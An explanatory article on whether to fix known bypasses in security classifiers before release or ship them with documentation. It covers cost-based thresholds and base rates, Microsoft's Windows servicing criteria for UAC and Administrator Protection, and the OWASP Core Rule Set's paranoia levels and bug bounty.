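# Known bypasses in security classifiers: when to fix them before release and when to ship with documentation

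## What a security classifier misses, and who accepts the remaining risk

A security classifier is a program that decides which inputs or actions to allow and which to block. Spam filters, antivirus programs and web firewalls are security classifiers, and so are the safeguards that keep an AI model from helping with a cyberattack. Some follow fixed rules and others are AI models. No classifier catches everything, and by the time one is ready for release, its makers usually know of some kinds of attack that get past it. They have to choose whether to fix those gaps first or release the classifier with a written warning and a way to watch for trouble. Software companies, open-source projects, AI developers and governments have made that choice in different ways. The reasoning is mostly arithmetic about errors and their consequences, but it also uses a few terms that have precise meanings in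 risk management.

Suppose a public library of software packages takes contributions from anyone, and programmers download the packages and run them. One malicious package can reach thousands of machines, so the library's operator runs every submission through a scanner. The scanner examines the code and computes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be malicious. Submissions that score above a fixed threshold are kept out of the library, and the rest are added.

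There are two broad ways to produce such a verdict. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the weakness of each in systems that watch computers for intruders. Signature detection compares input with descriptions of known bad behaviour. It is quick and reliable on old attacks but poor at detecting new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual, so it has some chance of catching a new attack, but a patient attacker can gradually change what the system treats as normal until it no longer flags his behaviour.

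The scanner can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a malicious submission that it lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless submission that it blocks. The miss rate is the share of *malicious* submissions that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of *harmless* submissions that the scanner blocks. Because the two rates are shares of different groups, comparing them doesn't show which error is more common. If harmless submissions vastly outnumber malicious ones, a 5% miss rate can mean far fewer errors than a 0.5% false alarm rate.

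### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the scanner block more, which reduces misses and adds false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Many programmers never choose a threshold because common software has a default. With two classes, the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn cuts at a probability of 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of scikit-learn's documentation, says this default is most likely not the best for the task at hand.

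A better threshold follows from what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that a submission is malicious, given everything the scanner has measured about it. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless submission and C_miss the cost of letting a malicious one through, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

Expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_block

Expected cost of letting through = p × C_miss

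Blocking is the cheaper option when (1 − p) × C_block is smaller than p × C_miss. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives the rule:

Block when p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a slightly more general version of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. C_block is then the *extra* cost of blocking a harmless item rather than letting it through, and C_miss is the extra cost of letting a harmful item through rather than blocking it. Only the ratio of the two matters, so operators who can't estimate either cost can still use the rule if they can say, for instance, that a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm.

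In an invented example, a false alarm costs $50 in wasted time and a miss costs $50,000 in cleanup. The threshold is 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%, so the scanner should block a submission that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Banks treat card transactions the same way. Elkan points out that refusing a large transaction can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate. In his example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, earns 2% on an honest purchase, loses $20 worth of goodwill by refusing an honest customer and gains $20 by refusing a thief. The break-even probability of fraud is then about 34% for a $20 purchase and under 4% for a $1,000 one. A single threshold for all items is therefore a simplification. A package that a million machines install automatically should have a lower threshold than one that nobody uses.

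Elkan describes a common mistake in applying this rule, which is to measure the costs of different outcomes from different starting points. For example, an operator might count an attack's full damage as a cost of every miss and again as a benefit of every successful block. That counts the harm twice and roughly halves the threshold, so the scanner blocks much that it should let through.

The scanner's score is often not the p in the formula. Developers tend to train a scanner on a collection in which perhaps half the samples are malicious, because real malicious samples are too scarce to learn from. In actual use, perhaps one submission in 100,000 is malicious. Elkan proves a correction for this difference. In odds form, it multiplies the odds implied by the score by the odds of a malicious item in real use, then divides by the odds in the training collection. A score of 0.99 means odds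 of 99 to 1, which the correction reduces to about 1 to 1,010, a probability just under the 0.1% threshold. With the costs above, the operator should therefore let the package in.

Elkan's correction allows for malicious items becoming rarer or more common, but it assumes that they still look the way they did in training. Attackers have good reason to make them look different.

### When attacks are rare

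When malicious packages are rare, even a scanner with a low false alarm rate blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose the library receives 1,000,000 submissions a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the scanner has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. On average, it misses one malicious package every two days and blocks about 5,000 harmless packages a day. Only about one in 530 blocked packages is malicious. If a person spends five minutes on each blocked package to release the harmless ones, the work takes more than 50 full-time reviewers.

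Axelsson works through the same problem with a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false alarm rate, the share falls only to 58%. The share of genuine alarms depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate rather than the miss rate.

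It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. A classifier that raises many false alarms also gives attackers cover. Axelsson cites burglars' advice, in print since 1948, to try the alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false ones.

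For the same reason, a setting with a higher miss rate can be the better one. Suppose the code library's operator raises the threshold until the miss rate is 20% and the false alarm rate is 0.05%. At the invented costs of $50 and $50,000, the daily totals are as follows.

| Setting | Malicious packages let in per day | False alarms per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 10 | 0 | $500,000 |
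| Miss rate 5%, false alarm rate 0.5% | 0.5 | 5,000 | $275,000 |
| Miss rate 20%, false alarm rate 0.05% | 2 | 500 | $125,000 |

Four times as many attacks succeed, but the total cost still falls by more than half. The threshold rule supports the same choice, since only about one in 3,000 of the packages that the change lets in is malicious, well below the break-even point of one in 1,000. If a miss costs more than $150,000, though, the setting with more false alarms is cheaper. Much of the disagreement about how strict a classifier should be is about the cost of a miss, C_miss, which is usually the figure people know least about.

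### Why a known gap is worse than an ordinary miss

The misses discussed so far depend on luck. An attacker who submits a malicious package has a 5% chance of getting it in and doesn't know beforehand whether it will pass. A known gap, by contrast, is a kind of attack that the scanner's makers know before release that it misses, such as code hidden in comments and strings that the scanner skips. Anyone who learns of the gap can use it as a bypass, which is a repeatable way of getting harmful items past a classifier, and no longer faces the 5% odds.

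Let m be the ordinary miss rate, b the probability that the bypass works, and q the share of attackers who use it. The share 1 − q who do not use it get through at the rate m, and the others get through at the rate b:

Effective miss rate = (1 − q)m + qb

With m = 5%, b = 95% and q = 20%, attackers without the bypass contribute 4 percentage points to the effective miss rate and those with it contribute 19, for a total of 23%. In the code library, this means 2.3 malicious packages get in per day, instead of the one every two days expected from the test figures.

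The maker can measure m and b in a laboratory, but q is harder to determine because it depends on what attackers know and want. Even at q = 5%, the bypass lets in as many packages as the ordinary misses do. The value of q can also change quickly. If someone publishes the bypass and q rises to 60%, the effective miss rate rises to 59%, even though the scanner hasn't changed and would get the same score on the original test collection. Axelsson expected something similar when he wrote that wider use of intrusion detectors would bring more attacks on the detectors themselves.

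The formula is still too optimistic in at least two ways. It holds the number of attackers fixed, but an easy bypass may attract more of them. It also treats all misses as equally harmful, although attackers who study a scanner's weaknesses may well do the most damage once inside.

A known gap differs from an ordinary miss because an attacker can exploit it without first searching for something that works, and the search is when an operator has a chance to notice him. Repeated attempts narrow the difference. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, 14 attempts give him better than even odds of at least one success, and whatever worked once may work again. But 13 blocked packages from one account are a strong hint of an attack, so limits on repeated attempts do much more against luck than against a bypass that works the first time. Lowering the threshold may not stop the bypass either,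 because a package that exploits a gap can score near zero.

### Residual risk and the person who signs for it

Every classifier leaves some residual risk, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as the portion of risk left after security measures are in place. For a release decision, it is more useful to distinguish between target and actual residual risk. This distinction comes from a framework by COSO, a body that writes guidance on corporate risk, and is quoted in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). The target is the amount of risk an organisation prefers to live with, and the actual residual risk, which is what remains after its managers have acted, should be no higher. NIST adds that senior leaders should state their risk tolerance with clear, measurable boundaries where they can.

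A measurable limit lets the library's managers judge whether a known gap is acceptable. If they allow no more than one malicious package a day, the scanner with only its ordinary misses passes, because it lets in 0.5 a day, and the scanner with the known gap fails, because it lets in 2.3. The managers do best to set the limit before they see the test results, since a limit chosen afterwards tends to match whatever the product achieved.

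An operator can get back under the limit without closing the gap by adding a compensating control. NIST's *compensating controls* entry defines this strictly, as a safeguard that an organisation uses in place of one from NIST's standard list and that gives "equivalent or comparable protection". Product teams often use the term more loosely, for any other protection that limits the harm from a gap left open. Suppose the operator also runs each new package on an isolated machine and watches what it does, and that this stops four out of five packages that use the bypass but none of the other packages the scanner misses. Then b falls from 95% to 19%, the effective miss rate falls from 23% to 7.8%, and the library lets in about 0.8 malicious packages a day, which is within the limit. The library stays within the limit only as long as the isolated machine catches packages that the scanner misses,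 and an attacker who finds a way past both can again get malicious packages into the library.

The remaining option is to accept the risk openly. SNIA, a trade body for the data storage industry, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", using the wording of the international standard ISO Guide 73. Its *risk acceptance* entry adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. By this definition, a team hasn't accepted the risk from a gap in its classifier unless it knew about the gap when it shipped, and it still has to monitor the gap after release.

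A senior manager with authority over the system normally accepts the remaining risk, and seldom the engineer who found the gap. In US federal practice, under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, only a senior official called the authorizing official can accept the risk of running a system, and they may not delegate that decision. The official can require repairs before authorizing the system, or refuse to authorize it. If the official accepts a deficiency, it stays in the assessment reports and the organisation monitors it for changes in the risk.

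Companies outside government have more freedom in choosing who accepts a risk. They usually call this person the risk owner. ISO Guide 73, as quoted in the *risk owner* entry of IADC's drilling-industry glossary, defines the term as the person or entity with "the accountability and authority to manage a risk". An owner needs both, because someone without authority gets blamed for risks they couldn't control, while someone who won't be held accountable has little reason to examine a risk before signing off on it. Tools for tracking security flaws can record the decision. For example, a full acceptance record in DefectDojo's *Risk Acceptances (Open Source)* includes an owner and an expiry date.

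The person who signs off on a risk may not be entitled to accept it on other people's behalf. When a federal agency accepts a weakness in its own system, much of the damage would fall on the agency, although NIST tells the official who signs to weigh harm to individuals and other organisations too. When the operator of a code library accepts a weakness and a malicious package gets in, the victims are mostly the programmers who download it, who did not agree to the risk. Telling them about the gap lets them protect themselves, but it may also alert attackers, which raises q.

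### Fix first, ship with documentation, or do not ship

A team with a known gap has three choices, which correspond closely to those of a federal authorizing official. It can treat the gap as a release blocker, a defect that must be fixed before the product ships. It can ship with documentation and monitoring, which means that someone accepts the residual risk, the team tells users or operators about the limitation, and the team watches for signs that attackers have started to exploit it. Or it can decide not to ship.

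Fixing a gap before release makes sense when the repair is cheap and precise, but many repairs are neither. Suppose the only quick way to close the gap in the code scanner is to block every package with some feature that attackers need, and 1% of harmless packages also have that feature. The fix would add around 10,000 false alarms a day, at a cost of $500,000 on the invented figures. The gap lets in 1.8 extra malicious packages, at a cost of $90,000. The fix would therefore do more harm than the gap, at least until q rises or somebody finds a better repair.

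The same miss rate can justify immediate release in one case and refusal in another, depending on what happens during a delay. If the code library has no scanner today, all 10 malicious packages get in every day that the team waits. A scanner with an effective miss rate of 23% would stop nearly eight of them, so waiting is more dangerous than releasing. Waiting is safer when the classifier guards something new, such as an AI model with abilities that nobody could previously use, because there are no attacks for the classifier to miss until the model ships.

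## Windows: Microsoft's written rule for which bypasses it patches

Microsoft decides which Windows flaws get a security update using the *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which it first published in September 2018. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws, applies the criteria to all supported versions. "Servicing" a flaw means issuing a security update or guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month.

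The criteria cover several features that act as security classifiers or supply information to one. AppLocker decides which programs may run. User Account Control (UAC) decides whether a program may have administrator rights, and often asks the user first. Mark of the Web is a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet so that it can take extra precautions with them. By default, Microsoft does not issue security updates for bypasses of AppLocker, UAC or Mark of the Web.

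The criteria apply to versions of Windows already in use, not to unreleased products. They still matter for release decisions, because a company that wouldn't patch a bypass after release has little reason to delay a release to fix it.

### Two questions about every flaw

MSRC asks whether a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to service. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance where that is commercially reasonable. If either answer is no, Microsoft will by default consider fixing the flaw only in a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

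A separate document, the *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for Windows*, describes four severity levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Under the draft criteria, a flaw had to be rated Critical or Important to meet the bar for servicing, according to Threatpost, a security news site. On an ordinary PC, a flaw is Critical if an attacker can take over the machine during common use without a warning or prompt. If the user sees a warning first, the flaw is only Important. Microsoft doesn't consider how clear the warning is or how likely people are to click through it.

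Microsoft also rates a bypass of a security feature, such as BitLocker disk encryption, as Important. A flaw that gives an ordinary local user administrator rights gets the same rating. A UAC bypass has much the same effect but does not qualify for an update, because Microsoft does not count UAC as a boundary or as a feature that it has promised to defend.

Microsoft uses separate criteria for AI systems, called the AI Bug Bar. Its *MSRC Glossary* describes them as a way to classify and prioritise flaws specific to AI and machine learning.

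### Boundaries, robust features and defence in depth

Microsoft sorts the protections in Windows into three classes, and the class largely determines whether a bypass gets a security update.

| Class | What the protection should do | Examples | Default for a severe bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Keep apart code and data with different levels of trust | The separation between two users, or between two virtual machines | Security update or guidance |
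| Robust security feature | Stop a specific threat, with no expected limitations in the design | BitLocker, Secure Boot, Windows Hello | Security update or guidance |
| Defence-in-depth feature | Make attacks harder, though the design may have limitations | UAC, AppLocker, Mark of the Web | No security update, but perhaps a fix in a later version |

The criteria list ten boundaries, and a component is not a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one. Some separations that look important aren't on the list, such as the one between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Administrators can already turn off security features and uninstall updates, so an attacker with administrator rights gains relatively little by breaking into the kernel.

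AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control both restrict which programs can run, but Microsoft promises to patch bypasses only in Application Control. The promise excludes bypasses that misuse a program the organisation has allowed or that require administrator rights. Application Control therefore counts as robust partly because Microsoft has defined some bypasses as out of scope. The maker of any classifier with a known gap could likewise list the gap as an exclusion and promise to fix everything else. Customers would then know about the gap, but it would be just as useful to an attacker.

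### Whether a bypass is harmless on its own

Microsoft argues that a bypass of a defence-in-depth feature "by itself does not pose a direct risk", because the attacker must also have found a flaw that affects a security boundary or use another technique, such as social engineering (tricking a person into helping).

This argument is strongest for features such as address space layout randomization (ASLR), which makes the positions of programs in memory hard to predict. An attacker who defeats ASLR still needs a memory flaw to exploit, and Microsoft can patch that flaw. The argument is weaker for UAC. To bypass UAC, an attacker must already have a program running on the machine, but may only have to persuade someone to open it, which Microsoft can't prevent with a patch.

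In a hypothetical attack, an attacker emails a malicious program to 10,000 employees, and 2% of them run it. UAC then shows those 200 employees a prompt to grant administrator rights, and half refuse, so the attacker gets administrator rights on 100 machines. With a bypass that suppresses the prompt, he gets administrator rights on all 200. As Microsoft says, the bypass would be useless if nobody ran the program, but here it doubles the number of machines the attacker fully controls. The harm less than doubles, because malware can read an employee's own files without administrator rights.

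Google Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, reports that malware regularly uses known UAC bypasses to gain administrator rights. UACMe, a public collection of these bypasses, lists 81 techniques. Microsoft has closed some in major Windows updates, though it never officially acknowledges such fixes. Others still work silently on the latest version of Windows 11. The share of attackers who use the bypass, called q in the code library example, is probably high for UAC.

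When an attacker can combine a flaw with behaviour that Microsoft intended, and the result belongs to a more serious class, Microsoft gives the flaw the rating of that class. If intended behaviour includes the accepted limitations of defence-in-depth features, leaving a gap in one of those features can make other flaws more urgent to patch. This doesn't help when the attacker relies on a person's mistake instead of another flaw, because MSRC then has nothing else to patch.

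There are still good reasons not to patch every bypass. Brian Contos, then chief information security officer at the security company Verodin, told Threatpost that some patches need far more work than others, and that Microsoft must also make sure a patch doesn't cause problems in other companies' software. Microsoft has since run into that problem with UAC. Microsoft's *Hardening administrative actions* (2026) says that security updates since September 2025 have strengthened the protections connecting sign-in and UAC, so computers that an organisation copied from one another without the proper preparation tool may fail to authenticate. Microsoft recommends rebuilding them. The updates are also evidence that Microsoft can still fix bypasses it labels "not serviced by default".

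Brian Gorenc of the security company Trend Micro told Threatpost that by announcing what it won't fix, Microsoft invites bugs in those areas, although he thought such bugs were very unlikely to affect users. On the other hand, customers who know that UAC isn't a security boundary can add a compensating control, such as giving employees accounts without administrator rights. Customers may not realise they need one because, as Gorenc pointed out, UAC feels like a security boundary to the people who use it.

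### From User Account Control to Administrator Protection

UAC's weaknesses come from its design. Microsoft introduced it in Windows Vista so that people with administrator accounts could do most of their work with limited rights. But the limited user and the administrator were the same account with different privileges, as Google Project Zero explains, and they shared files and settings. A malicious program with limited rights could change something that a program with administrator rights would later use.

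Windows 7 made silent bypasses easier. Users had been seeing many prompts when they changed system settings, so Microsoft let some of its own programs gain administrator rights automatically. Attackers could sometimes misuse those programs to gain the same rights without a prompt. Users can set UAC to ask every time, but few change the default. A prompt for a harmless change is like a false alarm, and Microsoft accepted more misses to reduce false alarms.

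Administrator Protection, a newer feature of Windows 11, reverses that choice. It asks the user to approve every administrator action, then runs the action under a separate hidden account that doesn't share files or settings with the limited user. The administrator rights last only until the approved program ends. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), malware can therefore no longer gain these rights silently. Malware can still trick the user into approving a prompt.

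Microsoft also made a stronger promise about fixes. In an early post about the feature, it said that the separate account made elevation, the step from limited to administrator rights, "a security boundary". A description in Eleven Forum's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, apparently copied from Microsoft, adds a promise to fix any reported security bugs and calls UAC "more of a defense-in-depth feature".

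The formal status of the promise is less clear. As of January 2026, Microsoft had not added Administrator Protection to the boundaries in its servicing criteria, under which a component isn't a boundary by default. The August 2026 documentation describes the separate account in almost the same words as the early post but omits the statement about a boundary. The change may be only editorial, because Microsoft has continued to treat bypasses as vulnerabilities. In June 2026, it fixed one that was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-42829. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry, *PT-2026-47877 · Microsoft · Windows 11 Version 24H2+2* (2026), lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft would not, by default, issue a security update for a similar bypass of UAC.

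### Nine bypasses in the preview version

Before releasing Administrator Protection, Microsoft asked James Forshaw, a Google Project Zero researcher with a long record of finding UAC bypasses, to help look for problems. In his account for Project Zero, Forshaw says he usually avoids testing preview versions of Windows because a bug may be in temporary code that Microsoft later removes, and because fixes made during the preview don't get a security bulletin, which makes them harder to track. This time, Microsoft assured him it would fix what he found, either before the final release or through a bulletin.

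Microsoft's design document did not fully define a bypass, so Forshaw assumed that an attack counted only if it gained administrator rights without a prompt, took over a program that already had them, or tampered with the hidden account's files or settings. He did not count old UAC techniques that still worked but now produced a prompt.

He found nine bypasses. Some were old UAC problems that already had public test code, and others were mistakes in the new feature. Microsoft fixed all nine, some in the update that introduced the feature and others in later security bulletins. It therefore seems to have released Administrator Protection while some of the reported bypasses still worked.

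That was easier to justify because administrators had to turn on Administrator Protection themselves, and the UAC mode it replaced had unfixed silent bypasses of its own. Waiting for every fix would have left those users with UAC. But an organisation that turned it on because Microsoft had called it a boundary may have expected more protection than it got.

Outside researchers can also pressure a company to fix flaws sooner. Google Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. It disclosed a flaw in the preview version of Administrator Protection after Microsoft failed to patch it properly, according to Neowin's *Google exposes Windows 11 security flaw after Microsoft fails to patch it*.

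In a second post, Google Project Zero (2026) traces five of the nine bypasses to the part of UAC that lets accessibility tools such as screen readers work with administrator programs. Researchers had known about weaknesses there for years. Microsoft had said fixing them wasn't a priority, though it sometimes fixed them anyway. One of the bypasses used a weakness that Forshaw had already described publicly. He thinks it "slipped through the cracks" because it was just a UAC bypass, and that more rigorous testing would have caught many of the old problems.

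Another bypass began with odd Windows behaviour that had been in Forshaw's notes for many years. He thought it might allow a UAC bypass, but he never found a practical way to use it. He saw no point in reporting it, because UAC wasn't a security boundary. Microsoft's changes for Administrator Protection then made the attack practical. It depended on five separate operating system behaviours, and Forshaw found it hard to say which of them was the bug. He does not necessarily blame Microsoft for missing it in testing.

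These cases weaken the argument that a defence-in-depth bypass is harmless by itself, because a later change to the software around it may make it dangerous. If researchers expect Microsoft to do nothing about a bypass, some won't report it, and Microsoft then can't check whether a new feature makes that old weakness dangerous. Microsoft also offers no bounty for UAC bypasses, which gives researchers one less reason to report them.

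Under its servicing criteria, Microsoft doesn't service a defence-in-depth feature by default if the feature relies on something else that isn't serviced by default. Administrator Protection shares much of its code with UAC, but Microsoft had promised to defend it as a boundary, so it couldn't apply this exemption. Forshaw argues that by making only small changes to UAC, Microsoft carried nearly 20 years of unfixed bypasses into the new feature. He would have preferred a bolder redesign, but suspects that the need to keep old applications working ruled it out.

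### Why the feature is still off by default

Microsoft released Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025 and disabled it on 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. Google Project Zero thought this problem was probably unrelated to the bypasses. The feature became available again in August 2026 for supported Windows 11 devices. Microsoft excludes its cloud PCs and Azure Virtual Desktop machines for now, and advises organisations to give users of those systems accounts without administrator rights.

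Updates have since brought the feature to Windows 11 devices generally, but it remains off by default. The German magazine IT-Administrator warns in *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* that it is already on in the security baselines, the sets of recommended settings Microsoft publishes for organisations. Using the feature with a baseline also caused errors in group policy, the system companies use to manage settings on many computers. An October update fixed those errors.

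Another problem appeared in October. On devices with Administrator Protection turned on, people without administrator rights could be unable to connect by remote desktop. Microsoft suggested turning the protection off until a permanent fix was ready, according to ITHome's *微软承认部分 Win11 设备不兼容 10 月更新，导致远程桌面连接故障*. An organisation that follows this advice goes back to UAC, whose bypasses Microsoft does not promise to patch.

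## Web firewalls: the OWASP Core Rule Set lets each operator choose the risk

A web application firewall is a security classifier that checks each request a visitor's browser sends to a website, such as a search or a login, and either passes it to the site or blocks it. It can also check the site's responses for leaked data. One attack it looks for is SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands into an ordinary field and the site runs them by mistake.

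The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for these firewalls, maintained by volunteers under OWASP, a foundation that works on software security. The rules run on a separate program called an engine, the best known of which is ModSecurity. Several commercial firewalls use the rules too, so the same set may protect both a personal blog and a bank. Microsoft decides for all Windows users which bypasses it will patch, whereas the CRS volunteers leave much of the decision to each operator because they can't know what each site has to lose. The operator's two main settings are how many points it takes to block a request and how many rules to run.

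### How a request collects points

According to the OWASP *CRS Documentation*, a rule that matches a request adds points to the request's anomaly score rather than blocking it itself. The points depend on the rule's severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. Once all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if the total is 5 or more. Responses have a separate score and a threshold of 4.

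Suppose a shopper's outdated app sends a request with a small formatting fault. The request matches one notice rule, scores 2 and passes. If its search field also contained what looks like a database command, the request would match a critical rule too, raising its score to 7, and the firewall would block it.

At the default threshold, one critical match is enough to block a request. If an operator raises the threshold to 10, it takes at least two. This weakens protection against some attacks more than others, because some are covered by many more rules. More than 50 rules deal with SQL injection, so a real SQL injection attack can easily score 15 or 20 and still be blocked. A rare attack on a network protocol may match only one rule and score 5, in which case the firewall detects it but doesn't block it. Raising the threshold therefore opens known gaps for whole kinds of attack, and OWASP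 CRS advises operators to do it only temporarily, while they deal with false alarms.

The points are also not probabilities, so an operator can't directly apply the cost-based threshold rule to them. The volunteers set them by hand, and two rules that match the same text can add 10 points for one piece of evidence.

### Four paranoia levels

The other setting, the paranoia level, controls how many rules run. Each level includes all the rules of the levels below it. The levels date from 2016, when the developers were preparing version 3 and had removed some rules from the standard installation to reduce false alarms. OWASP volunteers brought stricter rules back as an option. The default level has known gaps by design, since it misses some attacks that the project already has rules for.

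The table combines the documentation with the advice in OWASP CRS's *What are the Paranoia Levels*.

| Level | What it adds | Who should use it | False alarms to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | Most of the core rules | Everyone with a website, including beginners | Rare |
| 2 | More rules against code injection, including disguised attacks | Sites with real customer data, such as an online shop | Some |
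| 3 | Rules for less common attacks, and limits on special characters | Experienced operators with high security needs, such as online banks | Regular |
| 4 | Tighter limits on special characters | Experienced operators protecting their most valuable systems | Very many |

The first two levels can treat the same blog post differently. Suppose an author submits a post with an ordinary heading in HTML, the language of web pages. At level 2, the heading matches a critical rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. The request scores 5 and the firewall blocks it. At level 1, that rule doesn't run, so the post goes through. The blogging software may already allow only safe markup, but the firewall can't detect that.

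In OWASP CRS's *Working with Paranoia Levels* (2021), Christian Folini, one of the project's leaders, compares the levels to dogs. Level 1 rarely blocks legitimate requests, like a family dog that lets children pull its tail. Level 4 often blocks them unless the operator adjusts the rules, like a dog whose owner has to put it away before the postman rings.

Some security fixes also depend on the level. In September 2022, the project released an update for a bypass that let attackers extract restricted data undetected. OWASP CRS's *CRS version 3.3.3 and 3.2.2 covering several CVEs* (2022) advises users to install the update and run level 3 or higher. Operators who installed the update but stayed on the default level presumably remained exposed.

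### What an operator needs to know

Whoever picks the level and the threshold accepts the residual risk, even if they don't realise it. The project suggests that companies write a policy that ties the minimum level to the data a site handles: level 1 for no personal data, level 2 for names and addresses, and level 3 for financial data. Such a policy accounts for the harm a missed attack could do, but the operator still has to measure the site's own traffic to judge the harm from false alarms.

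In netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, 10,000 test requests to a site built with the publishing software Drupal set off more than 28,000 false alarms at level 4, nearly three per request. The usual remedy is a rule exclusion, which turns off a rule for a particular page or field. Folini says a security officer who asks for level 4 must also give the staff many weeks to write exclusions. Otherwise customers complain, and managers may switch off the whole rule set.

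Every exclusion also opens a gap that the operator knows about. The gap is small if the exclusion turns off one rule for one field, but large if it turns off all the SQL injection rules. Operators can limit these gaps by testing a higher level before enforcing it. During the test, the firewall runs the extra rules and logs their matches, but doesn't count their points towards blocking. The operator writes exclusions for the false alarms in the log before letting the new rules block requests.

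The OWASP Core Rule Set project leaves at least one known weakness in the default settings and explains it to operators. If visitors can add text to a page, such as a comment, an attacker may be able to make the response rules block that page for everyone. The project judges that such blocking generally does less harm than leaked data and web shells, which are programs that attackers leave on a server to control it. So it leaves the rules on by default, tells operators how to check whether they are affected, and gives them a way to turn the rules off.

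Operators who buy the rules as part of a commercial service may not have these choices. Some vendors hide the paranoia level or the threshold, and others set very different values. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for its customers' websites, offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default. In Cloudflare's *Evaluation example*, a request that scores 26 triggers a check on the visitor at the strictest setting and passes at the default. The CRS volunteers name Cloudflare in their documentation and call such high defaults "not a proper implementation of CRS".

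### Measured detection and false alarms

Cloudflare's choice looks more reasonable once false alarms are counted. In December 2025, the makers of a competing firewall sent about 74,000 malicious and 1.04 million legitimate requests through a range of products at their default settings. open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* gives these results for three products that use the Core Rule Set:

| Product | Attacks detected | Harmless requests blocked |
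|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity with CRS 4.20.0 | 92.3% | 18.6% |
| Microsoft Azure's firewall with CRS 3.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Cloudflare, with its own rules and CRS | 63.5% | 0.06% |

Suppose a site receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. At these rates, ModSecurity would miss 77 attacks and Cloudflare would miss 365. But ModSecurity would also block about 186,000 harmless requests, while Cloudflare would block about 600. For each extra attack it stops, ModSecurity would block around 645 more harmless requests. Few shops could turn away almost a fifth of their customers' requests, so an operator with those results would have to write exclusions before using the rules to block anything.

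A false alarm rate of 18.6% is hard to reconcile with the project's statement that level 1 rules hardly ever raise false alarms. open-appsec tuned none of the firewalls in its test, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the project says level 1 needs very little tuning. open-appsec also sells a rival product, which came first in the test. It has published its data and test program, so others can check the figures.

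*Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) provides some support for the detection rate. An automated attack tool sent 901 SQL injection inputs to a test site behind ModSecurity at level 1, and the rules missed 109 of them, a detection rate of 87.9%.

Unlike those two tests, *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compares the four levels. It tests the SQL injection rules in version 4.0.0 on 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless queries. For each level, it reports how many attacks the rules detected when the threshold was high enough to keep the false alarm rate at 1%. The researchers also trained machine-learning models to set the points for each rule, replacing the project's values.

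| Level | Attacks detected with the project's points | Attacks detected with learned points (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| 3 | 68.55% | 99.35% |
| 4 | 68.55% | 99.35% |

At the same threshold, level 4 catches at least as many attacks as level 1, because it runs all of level 1's rules and more. But the extra rules also add points to harmless queries. Keeping false alarms at 1% then requires a higher threshold, which lets through attacks that match only a few rules. An operator who moves to a stricter level and raises the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore end up with less protection.

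The learned points show that the stricter rules contain useful information that is lost when the points are set by hand. The advantage of learned points would probably be smaller on a new website, because Scano and colleagues trained and tested the models on queries from the same collection.

### The bug bounty before version 4

These tests mostly use attacks from public collections and automated tools, so they are a poor measure of how well the rules stop a skilled person who studies them to find a bypass. The project gave more attention to such people after June 2021, when a severe bypass was discovered that had been in the rules since 2017. In The Daily Swig's *Years-old WAF bypass flaw was discovered in June*, Folini said he had introduced the bugs himself.

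The project's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, produced no reports. Folini describes the second in OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program* (2023). Yahoo paid the rewards, and the bounty company Intigriti invited people who had already published firewall bypasses. For three weeks in April and May 2022, the invitees tried to write attacks that the rules wouldn't detect. Yahoo paid extra if they also supplied a fix, and these fixes closed perhaps a third of the reports.

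The bounty began within two days of the first release candidate of version 4, a near-final version for public testing. It brought in 175 reports containing 511 separate attack inputs. The volunteers had planned for about two findings a week. At that pace, 175 reports would have taken about 20 months.

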